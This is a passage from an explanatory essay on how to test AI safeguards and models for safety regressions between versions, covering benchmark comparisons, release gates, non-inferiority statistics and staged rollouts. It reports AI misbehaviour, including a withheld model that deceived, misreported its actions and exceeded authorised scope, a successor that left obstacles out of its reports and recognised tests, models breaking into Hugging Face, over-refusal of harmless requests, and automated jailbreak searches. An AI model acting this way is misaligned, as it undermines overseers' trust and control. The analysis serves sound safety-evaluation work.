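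|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2-0905 and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM-4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
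| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Four of the nine successors did worse, but only Grok's and GPT's increases in violation rate clearly exceed sampling noise. The five decreases could each be noise, although violations by GLM, MiniMax and Gemini became clearly less severe. OpenAI released other models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, so it's unclear from this comparison which update caused the increase. Claude's perfect score over 80 runs on 40 scenarios is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8% per scenario.

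The scenarios are artificial, and no person checked the scores. Li and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to compare versions, not to estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used human raters instead. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half with images, and the researchers sent the same prompts to two generations of four model families. Annotators who didn't know which model had written an answer gave 82,256 harm ratings. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

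| Models compared | Text only, old and new | With images, old and new | Overall change stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 4.3%, 26.2% | 6.7%, 27.4% | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3%, 20% | under 3%, 19% | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B and Large | 63%, 60% | 72%, 50% | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Omni | 32%, 33.5% | 36%, 35.4% | −5% |

The last column doesn't match the others. The GPT rates rise by about 21 points, but the column gives 8. The paper also reports a 4% fall for GPT on text-only prompts, although its own rates show a sixfold rise. For Qwen, the rates show almost no change. Both sets of figures show that GPT and Claude became easier to attack and Pixtral harder, but the sizes of those changes are unreliable. The newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer requests outright, so part of the increase may be a side effect of a deliberate attempt to make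 them more helpful.

### Old attacks and new models

A fixed set of prompts makes two versions easy to compare, but attackers don't reuse a fixed set. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for new attacks on each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search started with 400 harmful requests, combined them with disguises such as role-play and coded text, and kept the best attack of each type.

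| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to attacks found for that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Answers other than refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful answers to the original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worst in all three rows. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for a difference between two models to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The models also range from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so size could explain some of the pattern. Gemma 3 was the first of the four that could read images. Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its safety training, but has no access to the training details that could confirm it.

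An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, though many of those answers were harmless. This inflated success rates two to three times relative to the stricter count, and six to sixteen times when Mitra replayed attacks found for one generation on another. Under the old method, every generation failed every copyright attack, while the corrected success rates are between 16 and 34%. The corrected figures also depend on a small model's judgement. A larger model agreed with the small model's label on 34 of the 46 answers it had labelled harmful.

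Replaying old attacks could have hidden the regression. Attacks found for other generations worked on Gemma 3 only 4.5 to 6.7% of the time. A company that replayed its Gemma 2 attacks, which had succeeded 19.0% of the time, would have seen a large improvement, even though a new search showed that the model had become easier to attack. The original requests, which nobody had adapted to a particular model, did reveal the problem. So a company can keep a set of unadapted prompts for comparing models, but it also needs to search for new attacks on each new model.

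### Newer models are safer on average

In their main experiment, however, Nakao and Takemoto found that newer models tended to violate medical ethics less often. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for the hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, according to a language-model judge. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one. The trend held both among open-weight models and among those that companies keep private.

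Among 45 open-weight models, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate about 13 percentage points lower, and the association held after accounting for model size. This is substantial evidence against the idea that updates generally make models less safe.

An average over 72 models is weak evidence about any one update, however. A correlation of −0.612 means that release date accounts for about 37% of the variation in the models' safety ranking, so individual models could easily still get worse. The Claude and GPT families improved consistently, but Gemini and Qwen did not. Of 14 models trained further on medical text, only seven had a lower violation rate than the general model they came from.

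The GPT family improved in this study and got worse in Li and colleagues' study, but one measures refusal of harmful orders and the other measures honesty under pressure. An update could improve one of these behaviours while weakening the other. It could also make a model too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless robot instructions, more than other Claude models did, although the Claude family had the lowest violation rates.

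### Slow evidence

Trials with people take so long that companies may update the models before the results are out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the danger that a safeguard must address.

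After eight weeks, 5.2% of the group with language models had completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. In the first group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other, though this difference could be chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for completion rates of around 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

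The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. During the trial, participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Adding these models kept the trial close to what the public could use, but the results therefore describe a mixture of versions. The companies had released newer models by the time the paper came out.

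Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case for current models. Some of the findings should stay true for longer than others as models are updated. Participants struggled with cloning partly because the models gave them wrong genetic sequences, which a better model could fix. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. A text chatbot may still teach this poorly after several updates, but one that can watch through a camera and correct someone's technique may not.

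Evidence from before an update may still hold afterward. Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, discuss a study in which GPT-4, released in March 2023, simplified hospital instructions for injectable medicines. In 30 of the 153 subsections, at least one pharmacist found something missing. Nelson and Wright argue that newer systems, in which a second model checks the first one's edits, might avoid such mistakes. That is plausible, but until someone repeats the test on newer systems, their omission rate is unknown, and a hospital shouldn't assume that it is lower.

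### Updates under the same name

Researchers can plan around an update only if they know about it. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the same 12 multiple-choice cases in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Agreement with treatment guidelines rose from 8 to 10 cases for ChatGPT and Copilot, and from 5 to 6 for Gemini.

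Gemini's underlying model had changed from 1.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro, but the paper's main text lists only one model each for ChatGPT and Copilot. Their new answers could come from an unannounced update or from chance, because chatbots can answer the same question differently on the same day. If a chatbot chose one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two attempts would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), which would produce about four changes over 12 cases without any update. Asking each question several times on both dates would have helped separate the two explanations.

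A version number isn't always specific enough. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested two models called Claude 3.5, labelled July and October. The overall score rose from 69.7% for the July model to 75.2% for the October model, but accuracy on emergency medicine fell from 94.6% to 90.7%. The entire overall gain came from a set of yes, no or maybe questions that the researchers consider their least reliable test. Without those questions, the overall score fell from 91.7% to 90.1%. A hospital that saw only the name "Claude 3.5" wouldn't know which results applied to its product. Moëll and colleagues expect that hospitals will need to run such tests before they update a model.

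### What still holds after an update

A result still holds after an update if nothing it depends on has changed. The easiest results to keep are those about a single component, such as an input filter's catch rate on a fixed list of messages. Findings about people can also hold across several versions, although users get better at working with AI over time. Definitions of harm, neutral test questions and trial protocols can be reused, so the second test takes less work than the first.

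It is harder to tell whether a comparison between two designs still holds after an update. If one filter beats another on today's model, it will probably do so on the next, since the update affects both. But the size of the advantage may change. For example, the instruction that made medical chatbots more cautious reduced correct diagnoses far more in some models than in others.

Rates measured on the whole system, such as the rate at which attacks succeed, are the first results to go out of date after an update. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's final classifier system, but that system included a probe trained on a particular model. If an update replaces the weights and the probe, the result is still good evidence that the design can work, but much weaker evidence that the new build does.

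The strongest evidence also takes the longest to replace. A company with heavy traffic can collect enough harmless requests within hours to check a false-positive rate, but thousands of hours of red-teaming may take weeks. If the company releases a new model every six weeks, it may have only just finished red-teaming one version when the next is ready.

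## Testing each version against the last

A company that updates its product every few weeks can't gather all its safety evidence again each time, but it can check whether the new version is worse than the one people already use. This check can serve as a release gate, a rule that a new version must satisfy before release. Software can do most of the checking once people have decided what to measure and how much worse is too much.

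### The steps of a gate

For the nerve-agent filter and the model behind it, a gate could work like this:

1. Engineers freeze the candidate and record its exact version, including thresholds and routing rules.
2. They send a fixed regression set to both the candidate and the current version. It contains dangerous requests, harmless ones that look dangerous, and every past failure that the company has repaired.
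3. They send both versions a fresh test set that nobody who built the candidate has seen. They also search for new attacks on each version with equal effort, because replaying old attacks can hide a regression, as it would have with Gemma 3.
4. For each measure, a program calculates how much worse the candidate could plausibly be and compares the result with a margin chosen before the test.
5. If the candidate is within the margin on every measure, it passes. If not, the engineers repair it or collect more data.
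6. The company stores the scores, margins, test sets and decision, along with the reasons for any exception.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, also recommend testing each update on a persistent regression set, to see whether an old problem has come back, and on a fresh set, to see how the update handles requests its developers couldn't prepare for.

When a company improves a test, it has to rerun the old version of the model on the new test, or it can't tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test. In September 2026, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and rescored its GPT-6 Astra model on them. On the same day, it corrected the model's health scores because the earlier evaluation had been misconfigured.

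A gate can't catch a regression in something it doesn't measure. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) advise choosing measures that suit the deployment and looking at how an agent worked as well as what it achieved. An agent might finish a task correctly but break a rule on the way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both kinds, with tests of jailbreaks and hallucinations alongside tests of whether the model respects warnings and tells users when a search tool is broken. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its earlier model Sol.

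### Ruling out a rise of half a point

Suppose the current version gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous test requests, and the company will accept a new version only if it can rule out a rise of half a percentage point. A non-significant result on an ordinary significance test would not rule that out. If each version were tested on 500 requests and the old one failed on 10 and the new one on 15, the difference would not be statistically significant, yet the new version's true failure rate could plausibly be 2.6 points higher. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so a company that took "no significant difference" as a pass could make a new version more likely to pass by using fewer test requests.

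A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. It starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least the margin *δ*, and approves the version only if the results make that implausible. If the two versions fail at measured rates *p*ₒ (old) and *p*ₙ (new) on *n* requests each, the new version passes when

*p*ₙ − *p*ₒ + 1.645 × √[(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) + *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)) / *n*] < *δ*.

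The square root is the standard error of the difference. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives a version that is exactly *δ* worse a 5% chance of passing. For a version that is no worse at all to have an 80% chance, the company needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*² = 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.000025 ≈ 9,700

independent requests per version. If the old version fails on 194 of its 9,700, the new one can fail on at most 209. Half a point is worth about 48 failures, but the test allows only 15 extra, because it has to leave room for bad luck. Even so, one in five equally safe versions would fail the gate.

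Halving the margin quadruples the number of requests needed. Testing for rare failures takes even more requests. If the old version fails on 0.05% of requests and the company again wants to rule out an increase of a quarter in that rate, it needs about 396,000 requests per version.

Pairing can reduce the number a lot. The company sends the same requests to both versions and looks at the ones where exactly one version fails. If those make up a share *d* of all requests, and the two versions are equally safe, the number of requests needed is about

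*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *δ*².

If the two versions fail independently of each other, *d* is 3.92% and the company still needs 9,700 requests, though it only has to write one set instead of two. But successive versions usually share weaknesses. If half of each version's failures are on the same requests, *d* is 2% and about 4,950 requests are enough. If 80% are shared, *d* is 0.8% and about 2,000 are enough. A new version trained from scratch probably shares fewer failures with the old one than a small fine-tune does, so it needs a larger test.

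A gate usually has more than one measure. Requiring a version to pass all of them doesn't make a wrong approval more likely, because a version that is too weak on one measure still has to pass that measure, but it does make wrong rejections more common. With ten independent measures and an 80% chance of passing each, an equally safe version would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 21,000 unpaired requests per version for each measure like the one above. A company with a long list of tests will be tempted to overrule its gate, unless it makes the tests larger or decides in advance which few measures can block a release.

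### How small losses add up

Small losses can add up even when every version passes its comparison. If a gate compares each version only with the one before and allows it to be one percentage point worse, ten updates can raise a failure rate from 2% to 12%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when a new drug, shown to be not much worse than the standard treatment, becomes the standard against which the next drug is tested. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue that the risk is greater for software because companies can change it easily and quickly.

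Losing the full margin at every step is unlikely, because a version that much worse passes only 5% of the time. Versions with smaller losses pass more often. In the unpaired test with 9,700 requests, a version that is 0.25 percentage points worse than a predecessor with a 2% failure rate passes about one time in three. If a company kept submitting versions that were each 0.25 points worse than the last approved one, it would get ten approved in about 40 attempts, and its failure rate would rise from 2% to 4.5%. This can happen without anyone intending it, as in Feng and colleagues' example of a manufacturer that keeps making its product simpler or cheaper.

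Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances. If 20 updates are each exactly at the margin, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Twenty updates is not many. Recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include an October 2026 update to two GPT-6 models and another to one of them on 29 October.

### Approval policies with error guarantees

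Feng and colleagues looked for rules that would let a company update medical software automatically without this kind of decline. They call an update acceptable if no measure worsens by more than a set margin and at least one improves. The second condition matters because companies can profit from changes that help nobody. Drug makers, for example, have used such changes to extend patents and make it harder for competitors to compare products with theirs.

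The researchers compared six policies:

- Fixed never updates the first version.
- Blind approves everything.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the first version, with a 5% error rate.
- Reset tests each candidate against the latest approved version, also with a 5% error rate.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", tests each candidate against every version approved so far.
- BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", does the same but allows more risk when the product has been improving.

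BAC limits the average number of bad approvals within a window of updates. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so a slow decline counts as an error even if each step looked fine. The user sets the window and the limit, such as an average of 0.2 bad approvals per 15-update window. Each new candidate's test uses part of the limit, and that part becomes available again once the test has dropped out of the window. Spread evenly over 15 updates, a limit of 0.2 allows each test an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%. In the half-point example, that would raise the number of requests per version from 9,700 to about 14,700.

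Comparing a candidate with many earlier versions doesn't use more of the budget. BAC goes through them from oldest to newest and stops at the first comparison that the candidate fails. It can approve a bad candidate only by wrongly passing it at the first comparison it should fail, and the number of later comparisons doesn't affect the chance of that error.

BABR keeps a second list for benchmarks, which are approved versions that have each proved better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark adds to the company's error budget. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could easily inflate its approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

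They then simulated a diagnostic tool with two measures, sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). The margin was five points for both measures. The table shows specificity, and sensitivity was almost the same for the first two sets of candidates. Each figure is an average over 50 runs.

| Policy | Final version, candidates slowly declining | Final version, candidates rising and falling | Average over time, candidates retrained on more data |
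|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Blind | not shown | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 85.8% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. Reset approved almost nine updates and lost about seven points on each measure. BAC and BABR usually approved only one update and lost about a point.

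Baseline did well there but badly in the second simulation. Once the product had improved far beyond its first version, nearly any update was still better than that version, so Baseline approved more than 40 updates, good and bad. Comparing only with the first version can therefore let through a sudden decline, although it avoids the slow decline that comparing only with the latest version allows. A company that can't keep every old version running could at least compare each candidate with the latest version and the best earlier one.

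According to Feng and colleagues, the guarantees only slightly reduce the ability to approve good updates. That is true of the final product. In the third simulation, every policy except Fixed finished with a specificity of 95 or 96%. But users had to wait longer for the improvements under BAC, where specificity averaged 85.8% over the whole run, compared with 92.8% under Blind. Most of the gap comes from testing at all, since Reset, which also tests updates, averaged only 87.9%. For a safeguard that attackers are already getting past, the delay may do more harm than the testing prevents.

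Feng and colleagues' guarantees depend on the patients and the source of data staying the same, and on every test using newly collected, correctly labelled data. When they simulated candidates that were better than the current version at some times and worse at others, BAC approved updates that looked good only when tested. It finished with a specificity of 63%, 14 points lower than if the company had never updated. AI safeguards may resemble this simulation more than the others, because attackers change their methods and the version that best resists this month's attacks may not resist next month's.

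The guarantee also covers only one window at a time, so bad approvals can still build up over many windows. Feng and colleagues suggest having experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years and using an automatic policy in between. If a company releases a version every six weeks, a window of 15 updates lasts about 21 months.

### Using the same test twice

A fixed test set gets less informative as developers learn from it. Suppose a team makes 20 builds that all have a true failure rate of 2%, tests each on the same 2,000 requests and keeps the best. If chance affects each build's score independently, the winner will fail on about 1.4% of the requests. The apparent improvement is due to chance and would disappear on a new set. Chance tends to affect builds tested on the same requests in similar ways, which makes the false improvement smaller but doesn't remove it. Engineers can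 also overfit more directly, by fixing failures on the exact test requests but not on similar ones.

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit again and again to a leaderboard based on one hidden test set. Feng and colleagues cite two methods designed for this. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set amount, so entrants learn nothing from tiny, accidental gains. The reusable holdout reports the score on the training data unless the score on the hidden data is clearly different, in which case it reports the hidden-data score with some random noise added. Both methods limit how much the developer learns from each test. Feng and colleagues point out that neither can evaluate a change that adds a kind of information missing from the old data. For an AI product, a regression set of typed requests likewise can't test a new ability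 to read images.

A company can apply the same idea by letting engineers see individual results on the regression set but only a pass or fail on the fresh one. After a few releases, it can move the fresh requests into the regression set and write new ones. Each pass or fail still reveals a little about the fresh requests, so the test's error rate is no longer 5% if a team keeps resubmitting until it passes.

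### Counting changed decisions

Two versions can have the same refusal rate and refuse different people. To detect this, Abbas and colleagues propose a behavioural drift statistic:

*D* = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes.

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose each version refuses 500 of 10,000 requests, but the new one answers 150 that the old one refused and refuses 150 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is 5% for both, but *D*, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 3%. Reviewers can read those 300 requests instead of all 10,000.

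Repairing a safeguard changes its decisions, so a good update can have a high *D*. A harmful update can also have a low *D*. If both versions answer a medical question and only the new one gets the dose wrong, the error doesn't raise *D*. Abbas and colleagues therefore want *D* used alongside a correctness score.

Some answers change by chance, so the company should also run the old version twice on the same requests and compare its decisions. If they differ on 2% of requests, a *D* of 3% is much less alarming. Abbas and colleagues define *D* over real traffic but would estimate it on the regression set, which usually has a much higher share of dangerous requests. The estimate helps reviewers find changed decisions, but it doesn't show what share of users will notice a change. *RADE* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, so nobody has yet shown in practice how well the statistic predicts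 harmful updates.

The same count helps in planning a paired test. If the only outcomes are pass and fail, *D* is the share *d* in the formula for the number of requests.

### Proofs about updates

All of these methods test an update after someone has made it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for working out beforehand which updates would be safe. The method starts with a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an existing task. It then looks for a region around the model's current weights in which every setting of the weights meets the requirement. Any later update has to keep the weights inside that region.

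The simplest region is a box that gives each weight a lowest and a highest allowed value. To check a box, the method feeds in a test example and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that weights in the box could produce. The worst output in that range is a guaranteed limit on how badly any model in the box can do on that example. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. An optimiser then enlarges the box as long as the limit satisfies the requirement. When an update would move a weight outside the box, the method moves it back to the edge. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data or the training method, so a developer could in principle let customers fine-tune a model without the risk that they break the requirement.

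The guarantee still rests on a finite set of examples. If the method checks *N* of them, the error rate it measures has to beat the requirement by

√(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*)),

where *β* is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. For *β* = 5%, that is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and one point with about 15,000. The examples must also be a random sample of the requests that the guarantee covers. Attackers' future prompts are not, so a proof based on today's jailbreaks doesn't cover new ones.

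Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech and the sentiment of reviews. It did about as well as existing ways of preserving old skills, or better, and those offer no guarantee. But the networks were small or already trained, and in the photograph experiment only the last layer changed after the first task. In deep networks the calculated ranges become so wide that the method can allow almost no change to the early layers. An update that changes nothing always satisfies the guarantee, so a very tight limit on changes protects the old behaviour by preventing useful learning. For now the method suits small classifiers, perhaps including a safety filter, much better than a new generation of a large language model.

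### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult.

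*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and misreported its own actions in some tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

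Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding laziness. An agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there because the user doesn't want the agent to go further. If the gate had combined the two measures into a single score, a large gain in persistence could have hidden the drop in how well the agent stayed in scope. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, an update that falls too far on one measure fails, whatever it gains on another.

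Jain's "bar" suggests a fixed standard, while the press reports compare the model with its predecessor. A gate needs both, because a very safe product could decline until it barely met a fixed standard, and a company that only compared versions could keep releasing ones no worse than a bad predecessor. The statement gives no scores or threshold, so outsiders can't tell which of the two tests the model failed or by how much.

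Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". The card reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI may have judged the remaining loss small enough, or accepted it in return for other gains. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing how much more often the new models left out obstacles and how GPT-6.1 scored.

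The card also reports that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. It is normal for a gate to lead to such changes, but the adjusted models are new versions and have to go through the gate again, including its tests for whether they refuse harmless requests.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore mean that the newer model is worse. In the earlier example, a model that recognises 90% of tests failed 0.2% of the time in testing but 2% of the time in ordinary use. By the same arithmetic, an older model with the same test score that recognises only half of the tests would fail 0.4% of the time in ordinary use. The newer model could pass a non-inferiority test while being five times as likely to fail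 in ordinary use, so a gate should also check whether the new version recognises tests more often.

### Who sets the margin

Statistical tests can show whether an update stays within a margin, but not how large the margin should be. One way to choose is to convert the margin into a number of additional harmful answers. If a product receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 50 more harmful answers a month. That may be tolerable if the answers are insults, but it clearly isn't if they are usable instructions for making a nerve agent. In that case, a company would need either a much smaller margin or a different kind of evidence.

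The company that wants to release the update usually also sets the margin. Abbas and colleagues object to this because a looser limit makes more products look acceptable, and the people harmed may be neither customers nor shareholders. They want regulators, independent reviewers or the communities at risk to help set the limits, or at least for companies to publish the limits with reasons. They also argue that a company should never trade severe harms against revenue, and that each limit should hold for every affected group, not just on average. For example, if 5% of users write in a language in which the failure rate rises by eight points, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 points and stays within the half-point margin.

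With separate limits for each group, the gate requires far more testing, because each group needs thousands of requests of its own. Outsiders also know less than the company about what a given failure rate means in practice, and a regulator that set one margin for all products would get it wrong for many of them. As a workable compromise, the company could propose its margins before it trains the new version, and someone with no stake in the release could approve them and see the results. That would not have required OpenAI to act differently over GPT-6.1, but it would have let others check whether GPT-6.2 passed the same gate.

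## Releasing in stages and rolling back

A release gate catches only the problems someone thought to measure. To find others, a company can release a new version to a few people first, keeping the old version ready in case it has to roll back. A cautious company might use five stages.

| Stage | What the company can learn | Who bears the risk | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the version behaves on long, real tasks | Staff, and any outsiders an agent's actions reach | A serious action that nobody authorised |
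| Shadow deployment | How often a new filter flags real traffic, and how fast it runs | Almost nobody, since users still get the old version | Too many flags, delays or crashes |
| Trusted testers | Whether skilled people can break it, and how it suits their work | The testers and the people their work affects | A reliable way around a safeguard |
| Canary release | How ordinary users react to it | A small random share of users | A measured rise in harm or complaints |
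| Wider release | Rare harms, and how attackers adapt | Everyone | A confirmed severe case, or a rise in incidents |

Internal use comes first because a company can watch its own staff's work more closely than its customers'. Before giving staff access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran alignment tests that could have blocked that access. It restricted the model at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Software monitored every use that involved tools and alerted people who could stop the work. OpenAI also paused any project that didn't comply with the new rules.

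Staff are a poor substitute for the public because few of them ask the model for medical advice or try to misuse it. Internal testing can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models gained internet access during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

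Shadow deployment suits filters best. Anthropic's new classifiers only had to read live traffic, so the company could measure how often they would refuse it. For a new chat model, the company would have to generate a second answer to every message and throw it away, and it would never see how the user would have replied. An agent is harder still to test this way, because a shadow copy can't send an email or delete a file without affecting someone, so it has to work in a simulation.

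Trusted testers can use the product for real work and explain in detail what went wrong. *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a "small group of trusted partners". But a company picks such people because it doesn't expect them to misuse the product, so a month without misuse among them is weak evidence that the public won't misuse it.

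People in a canary release often don't know they have a new version, so they behave naturally, but they haven't agreed to the risk.

### What a 1% canary can find

Suppose a chat service handles 100 million conversations a day and sends 1% of them, or one million, to a new version. Common problems show up quickly. If the old version gives a bad answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the new one in 1.2, the new version will give about 1,200 bad answers on the first day instead of 1,000. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about √1,000, or 32, so a rise of 200 is very hard to miss. The company would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% significance level, after about 165,000 conversations with the new version, or four hours of its traffic.

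Rare harms take much longer to appear. If something goes badly wrong once in 10 million conversations, a canary that handles 1 million conversations a day will contain 0.1 cases a day on average. By the rule of three, it would have to run for about 3 / 0.1 = 30 days to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

One case wouldn't show that the new version was worse, because the old one may have such cases too. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases in 10 million, the canary would have to run for about three months. Companies rarely wait that long. For example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol seven days later, according to its *Research* page. A seven-day canary of this size would have only an even chance of containing a single case.

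| Share of traffic in the canary | Time to detect the common problem | Time for a 95% chance of one rare case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 hours | 300 days |
| 1% | 4 hours | 30 days |
| 10% | Under half an hour | 3 days |

With a larger canary, the company finds a rare harm sooner, but the same number of people are hurt on average before it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Reaching that chance takes 30 million conversations, which contain three cases on average. A 1% canary handles that many in 30 days, and the full service handles them in about seven hours.

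A small canary helps by limiting how many more cases occur after the first. Suppose the company needs three days to receive a report, confirm it and withdraw the version. In that time, an average of 0.3 more cases would occur in a 1% canary, compared with 30 after a full release.

These times also assume that someone recognises every case. If reviewers and user reports catch only one in ten, the 30 days become 300. Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot's advice, develop too slowly for a short canary to detect.

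### Checking early without raising false alarms

A team running a canary will want to check the results every hour so that it can stop as soon as something goes wrong. But an ordinary significance test keeps its stated false alarm rate only if the team checks once. If a team tests a harmless update at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 checks, the chance is about 25%.

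Sequential testing solves this problem. One version, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, is easiest to understand as a bet. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the failure rate has risen from 1 to 1.2 in 1,000. Each bad conversation multiplies the money by 1.2, and each good one multiplies it by 0.9998. If the rate hasn't risen, the average multiplier is

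0.001 × 1.2 + 0.999 × 0.9998 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the team should expect to have $1 however long it plays. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because anything higher would make the average more than $1. The team can check after every conversation, roll back if the money reaches $20, and still have no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

After *n* conversations, of which *x* were bad, the team has

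*L* = 1.2^*x* × 0.9998^(*n* − *x*) dollars.

After a million conversations, *L* reaches 20 if about 1,114 were bad. A single test at the end of the day would have raised the alarm at about 1,052, so a test that the team can check at any time is somewhat less sensitive at that point, but it lets them stop much earlier. If the rate has risen to 1.2 in 1,000, *L* reaches 20 after about 160,000 conversations on average, or just under four hours. If the rate has jumped to 1 in 100, *L* reaches 20 in less than three minutes, provided a program can grade conversations as they arrive.

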